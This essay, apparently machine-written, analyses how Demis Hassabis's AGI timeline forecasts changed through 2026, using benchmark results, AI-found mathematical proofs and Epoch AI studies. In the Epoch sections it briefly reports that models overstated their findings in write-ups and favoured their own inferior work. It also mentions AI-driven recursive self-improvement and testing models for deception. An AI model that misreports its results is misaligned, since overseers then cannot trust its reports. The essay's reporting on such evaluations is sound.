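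Much of that success came from a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of the task and feeds results back to it. Albergotti thought harnesses looked more like infrastructure than a breakthrough, which is fair but doesn't count against Hassabis's date. If ordinary engineering can make models much more capable, fewer of the remaining steps depend on new scientific ideas, which are harder to schedule than engineering.

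It is less clear that agents had closed any of the gaps he considered essential. Kostov, in *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030*, summarised an interview from around this time in which Hassabis said that AGI was on track for 2030 but that memory, consistency, continual learning and an understanding of the physics of the world remained unsolved. He had given nearly the same list in January, so his confidence rose without any item coming off it. At Stanford he said that "we can see what extra things are needed to be done" and that all the leading laboratories were working on them, so perhaps he now saw them as tasks rather than open questions.

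His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He told Axios that all the leading laboratories were focused on recursive self-improvement, which would clearly speed up research but also bring risks. So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive but the engineers still decided what to build.

How much this could bring AGI forward depends on how much of the work is coding. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research programme and agents make it five times as fast. The programme then takes 60% + 8% = 68% as long as before, so four years of work shrink to about 2.7. If coding took no time, the work would still take 2.4 years. These figures are invented for illustration, but any real programme has a part that faster coding doesn't speed up. For Hassabis, a large part of it is waiting for chips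 to run experiments on. "Obviously, there's never enough compute for the ideas that you have," he told Fast Company Middle East. Soft self-improvement could plausibly take a year or so off a forecast, but it can't justify the much shorter timelines of people who expect AI to take over the whole research process.

### What Google could show at the time

The most impressive demonstration at I/O was Google's agent platform, Antigravity 2.0, building a computer operating system on its own for less than $1,000. Albergotti estimated that the job would once have taken teams of engineers months. The demonstration shows that agents could by then keep a large project coherent over many steps, one of the abilities Hassabis had found lacking. But operating systems are among the best-documented programs, and models can learn from plenty of public source code for them, so the demonstration is weak evidence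 that an agent could design something unfamiliar.

Google's agent for the public, Gemini Spark, was more modest. It ran continuously in the cloud and could prepare a daily summary of what its user was doing. At first it worked only with other Google services and only for subscribers who paid $100 a month. Hassabis guessed that bringing it to ordinary users would take the rest of the year. He had avoided using OpenClaw, the best-known agent of the time, for any real work, because "it might leak everything". This was still some way from AGI, and it suggests that in May 2026 a lack of trust limited the wider use of agents as much as a lack of ability did.

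Hassabis told Albergotti that models like Gemini Omni, which makes video from any mixture of text, images, sound and other video, could be the key to robotics and AGI, because an AGI has to understand the physical world. He could imagine a system planning in pictures instead of words, as people often do, and thought that this was "almost certainly going to be needed". Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, was already testing models that would let a car simulate unusual or dangerous situations and react to them.

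Gemini for Science offered scientists a collection of tools built around Co-Scientist, a version of Gemini that can search the literature, handle citations and read graphs. Hassabis claimed only that areas of science were "being accelerated", and in April he had told the Y Combinator audience that he hadn't yet seen AI make a truly massive discovery. Helping scientists read faster is useful, but his definition of AGI requires the ability to invent theories.

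Google launched a smaller new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro that many had expected, and *Google I/O 2026* judged the company still short of the cutting edge in coding. So some of the evidence for Hassabis's forecast came from his competitors. The example he discussed with Axios was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. He called it "a good warning shot across the bow". His optimism is a little more credible because it rested partly on progress that brought Google no credit.

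### The charge that it was marketing

Hassabis made his remark at the end of more than two hours of product announcements. Google's chief executive had opened the day by saying people now want to see the value of AI in products they use every day (Pichai 2026, *I/O 2026*). A closing line about the singularity makes product updates such as a smarter search box sound historic. Rob Pegoraro, who covered the conference for PCMag, found it a little strange for a laboratory with real scientific results to talk this way. He called AGI a "somewhat vaporous talking point" that the industry had used to justify 60-hour weeks, among other things.

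Hassabis told Axios that his words "were a little bit provocative" and that he chose them because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. At Stanford he said that society needed to hear it, since "we don't have long to prepare for what that means". Levin said he understood that Google's press team might not have been thrilled, which suggests that the line wasn't the team's idea.

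The two motives are compatible. A warning that AGI is close is also an advertisement for a company that is building it, and Hassabis had a second company to think of. A week before I/O, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, announced that it had raised $2.1 billion. At Stanford he suspected some of his peers of ulterior motives such as raising money. The better defence of his forecast is that it didn't depend on the occasion. The slogan was new and had a purpose, but he had forecast the same year to a room of founders three or four weeks earlier, when he had no product to launch.

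The urgency also comes partly from what Hassabis expects before AGI arrives. He told Axios that the coming year of agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He told Fast Company Middle East that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats worse within a year or eighteen months. Governments would have to deal with those threats whether AGI came in 2029 or 2040.

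### Economists, and people who are too certain

"My economist friends, I feel, are still not taking this seriously enough," Hassabis told Axios. At Stanford he said they were "pretty skeptical" and wanted to know where AI was showing up in GDP. He answered that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century, and that somebody ought to be planning for it. He wished for another Keynes to work out how an economy without scarcity would function.

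This doesn't answer the economists. They were asking for evidence that the technology was already changing output, and he replied with a forecast of how much it would change output later, which assumes what they doubt. A better reply would have been that, by his own account, agents had become useful only that year. If software development makes up 2% of an economy and agents make it 50% more productive, total output rises by about 1%, and that gain would be spread over several years and hard to detect. National statistics could therefore look ordinary until shortly before AGI. This makes the economists' question a weak test of a forecast for 2030, though it is a good test of grand claims about what AI had achieved by 2026.

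Some technologists were also sceptical. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, thought AGI was still decades away. He and Hassabis had similar access to the field, so a difference of decades suggests that either the evidence of 2026 did not settle the matter or they meant different things by AGI.

Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" when there was "huge uncertainty". He made a similar remark on stage at I/O without naming anyone. Pegoraro suggested he meant Dario Amodei, who had warned of mass losses of white-collar jobs, and Elon Musk, who had talked of human extinction. Pegoraro also pointed out that Hassabis had signed a public statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction.

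Hassabis dislikes confident forecasts, but a window of two or three years for something nobody has built is a very confident one. A margin of one year is hard to reconcile with huge uncertainty, and in 2024 he had declined to give Patel specific numbers at all. He might say that the uncertainty is about what AGI will do to society, not about when it will arrive, and he was talking about consequences when he made his complaint at Stanford. But the timing depends on unsolved scientific problems, and people are not obviously better at predicting those than at predicting the job market.

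### ARC-AGI-3

The objection with the most data behind it came from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It is the third in a series of benchmarks that François Chollet devised to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. People could solve it reliably. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports that, among the leading AI models at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok-4.20 scored zero. Critics could cite these failures at simple games against Hassabis's claim in May that agents were starting to work.

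The test puts an AI agent into a small two-dimensional game without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to try things, notice what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. Each game has several levels. ARC Prize keeps language and outside knowledge out of the games as far as possible, so that a model can't rely on what it has read. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that real tasks also require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt.

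To score well, an agent has to complete levels efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level an agent completes, the scorers compare its total number of actions, including those spent exploring, with a human baseline. A level can earn between 0% and 115%. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, and the final score is the average over all games, which can't exceed 100%. An agent that takes far more actions than a person needs to complete a level gets little credit for it. A score below 1% therefore means that a model learned very inefficiently, not that it could do less than a hundredth of what people can.

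Hassabis didn't discuss the test at Stanford, but its result fits what he had been saying about "jagged" intelligence. He could have accepted the result without changing his forecast date, because a score measures systems' current ability and not their rate of improvement, which turned out to be very high.

| Model | When | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.37% |
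| GPT-5.6 Sol | By late July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By early September 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

The scores from October onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Better reasoning explains some of the increase. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people, and that it translated puzzles into algebra without being told to.

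The rest came from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics, so OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that it did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up threw away the model's reasoning as it went along. The engineers let the model keep that reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long session so that they still fit. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these changes.

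ARC Prize later reported results for both arrangements. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while its provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and allows compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $19,000, and 62.7% with the standard harness, at $26,000. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score needed the adapter, a "special test setup". The setup seems reasonable, since a person taking the test would remember their reasoning from one move to the next, but the score's dependence on it is informative. In ARC Prize's separate competition, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, the best entry reached 72.56%. Several smaller models released in the autumn still scored below 6%.

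By September, the low scores were no longer evidence against a 2030 date, but the high scores only modestly support it, because the test covers a narrow part of what Hassabis means by AGI. It doesn't require inventing theories or controlling a body. The memory that raised the scores also has to last only until a game ends, while the continual learning on his list would have to last for years.

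## June to December 2026: a shorter estimate and new evidence

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in which he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He gave no year. If "a few" means three or four, he was estimating 2029 or 2030, which is consistent with his May forecast. The phrase would fit a somewhat shorter or longer estimate nearly as well. He defined AGI much as before, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

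Most of the essay is about how to use the time left. Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced models, paid for mainly by the industry and overseen by the government. He based the idea on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers in this way. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier". Its developer would give it to the body up to 30 days before release so that experts could test it for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Submitting models would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

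He told Axios that he hoped to see the body working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He thought that within 18 months, openly available models that no government could control might have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. In October he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", which is more consistent with a voluntary start than with his hope that compulsory tests "could quickly follow".

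A 30-day review would hardly affect when AGI arrives, since a laboratory can work on its next model while the testers examine the last one. But the proposed body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, which could push AGI past the end of any window Hassabis has given. He hasn't said whether his dates allow for a slowdown. He probably assumed that the race would continue, which isn't the outcome he was campaigning for.

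### Two remarks without dates

A range of "2 to 5 years" was also attributed to Hassabis, but it may have come from a headline writer. Its source, The AI Corner's newsletter *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, quotes him on ten topics from a Semafor interview, but none of the quotations includes the range. The newsletter also gives "2 to 3 years" for the arrival of biological and nuclear risks, where Hassabis said "maybe in the next couple of years".

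It mentions the US government's freeze on Anthropic's Fable 5, so it dates from June or later. The interview is probably the one Hassabis gave Albergotti on 19 May, because the two cover the same topics, including Gemini Omni and planning by simulation. "2030, plus or minus a year" was about two and a half to five and a half years from that day, and someone may have rounded it down.

The AI Corner also summarised an 81-minute conversation between Hassabis and the computer scientist Wendy Hall at a WCIT event. This summary quotes his date directly: "Around four or five years... so around 2030." It also says, in paraphrase, that he put the odds of 2030 at 50% and still expected to need one or two breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Hall rejected both his framing and his timeline on stage.

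The newsletter presented the 50% estimate as new, although Hassabis had given Bloomberg the same odds in January. It appeared after he changed jobs in August, but the conversation could have taken place earlier. Four or five years from spring 2026 comes to about 2030, but from autumn it would mostly fall in 2031. So the remark is poor evidence that he still had 2030 in mind by the time of his next forecast.

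### A new job in August

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took charge of the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Google published the messages to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Sundar Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture.

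The announcement doesn't show whether Hassabis had seen something that shortened his timeline. "Close at hand" isn't a numerical estimate, and he might have given up daily management because he thought AGI was near, because a product was late or because he preferred science. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and several leading researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had gone to competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

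The move affects how much weight his later forecasts deserve. He no longer had to sell Gemini from day to day, which removed one reason to sound optimistic, though he still held a senior post at Alphabet and had a drug company to promote. He also had a little less direct contact with the work, though he still advised the people who build the models.

### "Nearer and nearer"

The shorter estimate came in October, in a profile for the Wall Street Journal's magazine, which had named Hassabis its technology innovator of the year. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he now expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala paraphrases that range but quotes Hassabis as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

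Counted from the interview's publication, the window runs from October 2028 to October 2029, with a midpoint in April 2029. It is the first range he had given that ends before 2030. As far as the reports show, he attached no probability to it, so we can't tell whether three years was a firm limit or the point by which he thought AGI more likely than not. The Chinese technology writer 程 (2026) made the forecast sound firmer in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis, shelved by Google, changes his story on AGI"), writing that AGI would arrive "completely" within the range. 程 also joked that a competitor's AGI had already arrived the month before, so Hassabis must be using the term for something else. That inference is fair, since Kanchwala reports that Hassabis still meant a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, to be checked with the Einstein test.

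His reasons for shortening the estimate are harder to establish. The French site 24matins, in *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), attributes the change to progress in agents, but its evidence is what he told Axios in May, when his estimate was still 2030. The Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), in *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), points to Isomorphic Labs. The company had reported that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to other molecules, and it planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. These results are impressive, but they come from a specialised system and are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

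### Which estimate did it replace?

Outlets agreed on the new range but disagreed about the previous one. According to Kanchwala, the magazine compared the new range with "three to five years" from earlier in 2026. 澎湃新闻 wrote that Hassabis had given that figure repeatedly earlier in the year, and 程 wrote that he had shortened "five to ten" to "three to five" at the start of 2026. But at Davos in January he was still saying five to ten. Panda's (2026) February report from India was headlined *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts artificial general intelligence within 8 yrs*, which gives only the latest date, February 2034.

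The most likely source of "three to five years" is his May forecast. If 2030 means mid-2030, "plus or minus a year" runs from mid-2029 to mid-2031, which was three to five years away in May 2026. 澎湃新闻 seems to have combined the two forms, because it reports that he told Stanford "three to five years, with an error of no more than one year". His actual words there, quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*, were "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year".

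The midpoint of Hassabis's October forecast is about 13 months earlier than the midpoint of his May forecast. His range went from "three to five" years to "two to three", which lowers the middle by a year and a half, but five months of that reduction is time that had passed since May. Compared with his January estimate of "five to ten years", the midpoint is more than four years earlier. The May comparison is the better one because May was his last clear estimate before October.

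| When and where | Words | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|
| Probably May 2026, Semafor | "2 to 5 years" (headline only) | About May 2028 to May 2031 |
| July 2026, essay | "only a few short years away" | None |
| Undated, with Wendy Hall | "Around four or five years... so around 2030" | Around 2030 |
| October 2026, Wall Street Journal's magazine | Two to three years (paraphrase) | October 2028 to October 2029 |

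The October range seems to be the latest he had given by early December. Other people's results were better evidence about his forecast than his own remarks.

### Famous problems in mathematics

In the last week of July, OpenAI briefed officials in Washington on a model called Astra, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. OpenAI said the model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Results on more famous problems followed.

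November brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers s. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The real parts of these other zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, so Hassabis was right when he told Perrigo in the spring of 2025 that AI would soon solve one.

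On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator turns each vector in a space into another vector, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable, complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. In two or more finite dimensions the answer is yes, because every complex matrix has an eigenvector, a vector that it only multiplies by a number, and the line through that vector is invariant. In infinite dimensions an operator may have no eigenvectors. Claude built an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month that an internal Anthropic model found the argument,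 the company's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results are strong evidence of originality in one respect. The problems were unsolved, so the solutions could not have been in the training data, and the machines must have produced something new. In an Einstein test, later physics may leak into the training data. The counterexample is especially interesting because it is a construction. Claude had precedents, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space decades earlier, but generations of mathematicians had the same precedents.

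Whether a solved problem counts towards the Einstein test depends on how much of Einstein's work was solving problems that others had posed. Some of it was. By 1901 physicists knew that the equations for light didn't fit with Newton's mechanics, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity allowed. A machine trained on old texts would find these puzzles in them. But they were stated less exactly than the Riemann hypothesis, which has to be proved or disproved from fixed, agreed axioms. Einstein had to decide which accepted assumption was wrong, and he gave up the idea that time is the same for everyone.

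So the proofs should count as partial evidence. They show that AI can find long, unfamiliar routes to a fixed goal, an ability that discovering relativity would also require. They don't show that it can choose the goal or see that the assumptions need changing, and Zahavy thinks present systems lack the latter ability. Hassabis had set the same standard before any of these results, when he told Perrigo that he wanted a machine that could pose such problems, so it was not a response to them.

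The proofs are also weak evidence of reliability, because a proof checker throws away the failures. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If a model proves a theorem in only 1 of every 100 attempts, a laboratory that can pay for 300 attempts will probably get a proof. The proof is still good mathematics, but an assistant that gets one try at booking a flight has to be much more reliable.

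### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran a small-scale test similar to the Einstein test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, InnovationEval, which measures whether a model can find a new machine-learning method that matches the improvement reported in a recent paper it has never seen. The model's method can differ from the paper's.

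The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, which lets a model teach itself from its mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single score for a long answer raises the same credit assignment problem as a game of Go: it is hard to tell which steps helped and which hurt. With SDPO, the model reviews its failed attempt alongside feedback, which improves its predictions. It is then trained to match those predictions without the feedback.

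The test measures a model's method by the share of SDPO's gain that it achieves:

(model's result − starting result) / (SDPO's result − starting result)

If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, for instance, a model that achieved 15% of that gain would have reached 51.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, the highest share of any model that didn't know about SDPO, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings.

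Two newer models had already learned about SDPO, so the kind of leak that threatens the relativity test also compromised this one. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so a lack of original ideas can't be the whole explanation, and some of the difficulty must come from getting an idea to work.

SDPO is a high standard for comparison. People thought the method worth publishing, Epoch thought it worth copying, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. It is also only one method, and a model that failed here might have done well on another. The Einstein test is harder still, since almost every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed it. For someone who thinks AGI has to pass that test, 15% of the gain from one good idea in machine learning is a discouraging result.

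It conflicts with the proofs less than it first appears to. A computer can check each step of a formal proof quickly and with certainty. A new training method has to be tested in experiments that are slow, expensive and noisy, and the researcher has to decide from a few of them which idea to spend the rest of the money on. Hassabis drew the same distinction at Davos. The results since May support his account of which subjects would come first. They give less reason to bring forward the date for the last subjects, which determines when AGI arrives under his definition.

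### Work at Epoch's own standard

Epoch's second study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, came out on 17 November. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

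An average of 82% without a single full pass is close to what Hassabis means by jagged intelligence. Most of each piece of work was good, but some part was not good enough to hand over. He had proposed that experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw in an AGI, but the graders found shortcomings in every task. Epoch is one employer with its own habits, and its staff are specialists, so a model could fail every task and still do what most people can. The study is therefore stronger evidence against full AGI in 2026 than against Legg's minimal AGI.

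How the models failed is more informative than their scores. In research tasks they recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A scientist with these habits could still prove theorems, because a wrong proof can be shown to be wrong whatever its author thinks, but would keep defending the first theory that came to mind if there were no outside check.

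The two Epoch studies used different models and tasks, but both found that the models judged their own work poorly. This is a reason to doubt that AI will improve itself without help, because each round of improvement depends on judging the last one correctly.

### Continual learning, and the pace of research

None of these results shows much progress in continual learning, which Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January nobody had solved. A model can work on a theorem for a long time, keep notes and finish the proof without getting better at mathematics. SDPO comes closer, since it turns mistakes into lasting changes in the model, but developers apply it during training, with feedback they trust. A model that kept learning after release would have no such feedback. If it preferred its own inferior answers, as the models in Epoch's November study did, it would sometimes learn the wrong thing and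 retain it.

The best argument for the October estimate is that research had sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a study of Anthropic published in November by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

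In late October 2026, the middle of 2030 was 3.7 years away. To fit the same work into 2.5 years, the middle of Hassabis's new range, research would have to go roughly 1.5 times as fast as he had assumed in May. That is well inside METR's range. But METR was comparing with 2024 and 2025, and by May Hassabis had already seen coding agents make engineers more productive, so his earlier date may have included some of the speed-up. He also gave the new estimate two weeks before the study came out, so if faster research persuaded him, he must have seen it at Google or heard of it elsewhere.

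METR's doubling also relies on an index of benchmark scores, and Epoch's graders found a 17-point gap between two models that such an index ranked about equal. The index may rise quickly while progress on what Hassabis says is missing is slower. If laboratories lack the idea for a method of continual learning, they could halve the time it takes to train and test each new model and still wait years for one. Faster research would help a great deal if they already have the idea and only need to make it work at scale, and an estimate of two to three years would then be much easier to believe.

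## Did the forecast move? All the dates compared

Whether Hassabis changed his forecast depends on which of his statements we compare. The table lists them all but leaves out the "2 to 5 years" in a newsletter's headline, which no quotation from him supports. A single date is also used as the midpoint, but there is no midpoint when he gave only a latest date, because he didn't say how early AGI might come.

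| Date said | Words | Forecast window | Midpoint | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, as he recalled it from 2024 | "20-year project" | Around 2030 | 2030 | – |
| 2015 | "a generation of talented researchers" | About 2035 to 2045 | 2040 | 10 years |
| November 2015 | "many decades away" | 2045 or later | – | – |
| March 2022 | "in the next decade or two" | By 2032 to 2042 | – | – |
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | About 2026 to 2033 | Late 2029 | 7 years |
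| February and August 2024 | Within the next decade | By 2034 | – | – |
| Autumn 2024 | "as soon as 10 years" | Autumn 2034 or later | – | – |
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 | January 2029 | 2 years |
| February 2025 | "perhaps 5 years or something away" | About early 2030 | Early 2030 | – |
| March to June 2025, several times | Five to ten years | March–June 2030 to March–June 2035 | September–December 2032 | 5 years |
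| May 2025 | "just after" 2030 | About 2031 | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | "like 5 to 10 years away" | December 2030 to December 2035 | June 2033 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | "same kind of timeline" as 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by 2029 or 2030 | – | – |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 | July 2033 | 5 years |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | – | – |
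| April 2026 | "2030 or something like this" | Around 2030 | 2030 | – |
| May 2026 | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | Mid-2030 | 2 years |
| July 2026 | "only a few short years away" | – | – | – |
| Undated, 2026 | "Around four or five years... so around 2030" | Around 2030 | 2030 | – |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | April 2029 | 1 year |

### The case for an unchanged date

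Hassabis's May 2026 estimate centres on 2030, the year a 20-year plan started in 2010 would end. The calendar dates he named or accepted from February 2025 to May 2026 all fell between 2029 and 2031.

In June 2025, an interviewer pointed out to Hassabis that the 20-year mission was about 15 years old and asked whether it was on track. Hassabis said it was "pretty much dead on track". The interviewer concluded that AGI was five years away, and Hassabis said yes, then gave it a 50% chance in the next five to ten years. A reporter could take either 2030 or 2030 to 2035 from that conversation without misquoting him.

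The earlier record doesn't fit well with an unchanged date. In 2015 Hassabis publicly pointed to 2035 or later. His windows from March 2022 to August 2024 include 2030, but "within the next decade" covers every year of that decade, so it doesn't show that he had 2030 in mind. The October 2026 range ends before 2030 begins. The founding plan also had no stated margin. If the founders would have accepted anything from 2025 to 2035 as "around 20 years", nearly all his recent forecasts agree with the plan, but that agreement is very weak evidence that the date stayed the same.

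### The case for a shorter one

Sherwood News compared Hassabis's June 2025 forecast with his May 2026 one, under a headline that put AGI "3 to 4 years away". Between the two, the midpoint moved about two and a half years earlier, from December 2032 to mid-2030, and the range narrowed from five years to two.

If the May 2026 window runs from mid-2029 to mid-2031, its early end is one year earlier than in Hassabis's 2025 forecast of "five to ten years", and its late end is four years earlier. Most of the shortening therefore comes from dropping 2032 to 2035. If Hassabis seriously thought in 2025 that AGI might take that long, he changed his view substantially in eleven months. If he said "ten" only because "five to ten years" is a stock phrase, his May 2025 estimate of "just after" 2030 is a better starting point, and his forecast moved by a year at most.

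### There and back

The January 2025 range complicates both accounts. Its midpoint is about a year and a half earlier than the May 2026 forecast's, and only three months earlier than the October forecast's. On this comparison, Hassabis's forecast moved later, to 2033, then returned to roughly where it started.

Some accounts of Hassabis's forecasts leave out part of the record. 程 wrote that Hassabis had long held steady at five to ten years or more, which leaves out his shorter forecast from January 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) left out the longer range in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published that April. They wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and linked to Hassabis's January interview, although he had given reporters the longer range about two weeks before they published. Kanchwala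 at least warned readers that outlets were using different earlier figures.

We can also check for a rolling horizon. For any two forecasts, the rate at which AGI got closer is

(years ahead in the first − years ahead in the second) / years between them

A rate of 1 means that the forecast date did not change, and a rate of 0 means that it moved one year later for every year that passed. A rate above 1 means that the date moved earlier. The table measures years ahead to the midpoint of each forecast range and treats the founding plan as running from mid-2010 to mid-2030.

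| Forecasts compared | Change in midpoint | Rate | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 plan and May 2026 | None | 1.0 | Right on schedule |
| March 2025 and January 2026 | 10 months later | 0 | Always five to ten years away |
| June 2025 and May 2026 | 2.5 years earlier | 3.6 | Forecast shortens sharply |
| January 2025 and October 2026 | 3 months later | 0.9 | Little change in 21 months |
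| January 2026 and October 2026 | 4 years 3 months earlier | 6.7 | Timeline collapses |
| May 2026 and October 2026 | A little over a year earlier | About 4 | "Nearer and nearer" |

A reporter could therefore present the October forecast as a three-month delay or as an advance of more than four years. Hassabis's predicted date moved later as time passed only during the ten months when he was repeating "five to ten years", so his longer record doesn't fit the old joke that AI is always 20 years away.

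The high rates come from one-off revisions and could not continue. If a forecast 2.5 years ahead kept shrinking at a rate of 4 years per year, it would reach zero in about seven and a half months, which would put AGI in June 2027.

### Did everyone else move too?

Other people's forecasts help show whether Hassabis's forecast moved because he changed or because the evidence did. In January 2025, when Hassabis gave his shortest range of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sounded more confident. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". A month earlier, the company had shown o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through hard science and mathematics questions. Altman gave no year in that passage, though TIME reported that he expected AGI during Donald Trump's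 presidency, which ends in January 2029.

The forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first author of *AI 2027*, then followed much the same pattern as Hassabis's. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026 because real-world progress had been slower than he expected. Hassabis's midpoint was at its latest, July 2033, that same month. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the group Kokotajlo works with, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Hassabis's estimate also moved earlier that spring.

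Voss's account also has a baseline problem, because it starts from 2027, which was the most likely year rather than the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues have said their medians were somewhat later, so the delay to 2034 was shorter than seven years. The account appeared in October 2026, nine months after the change to 2034, and by then Kokotajlo had become more optimistic about automated coding.

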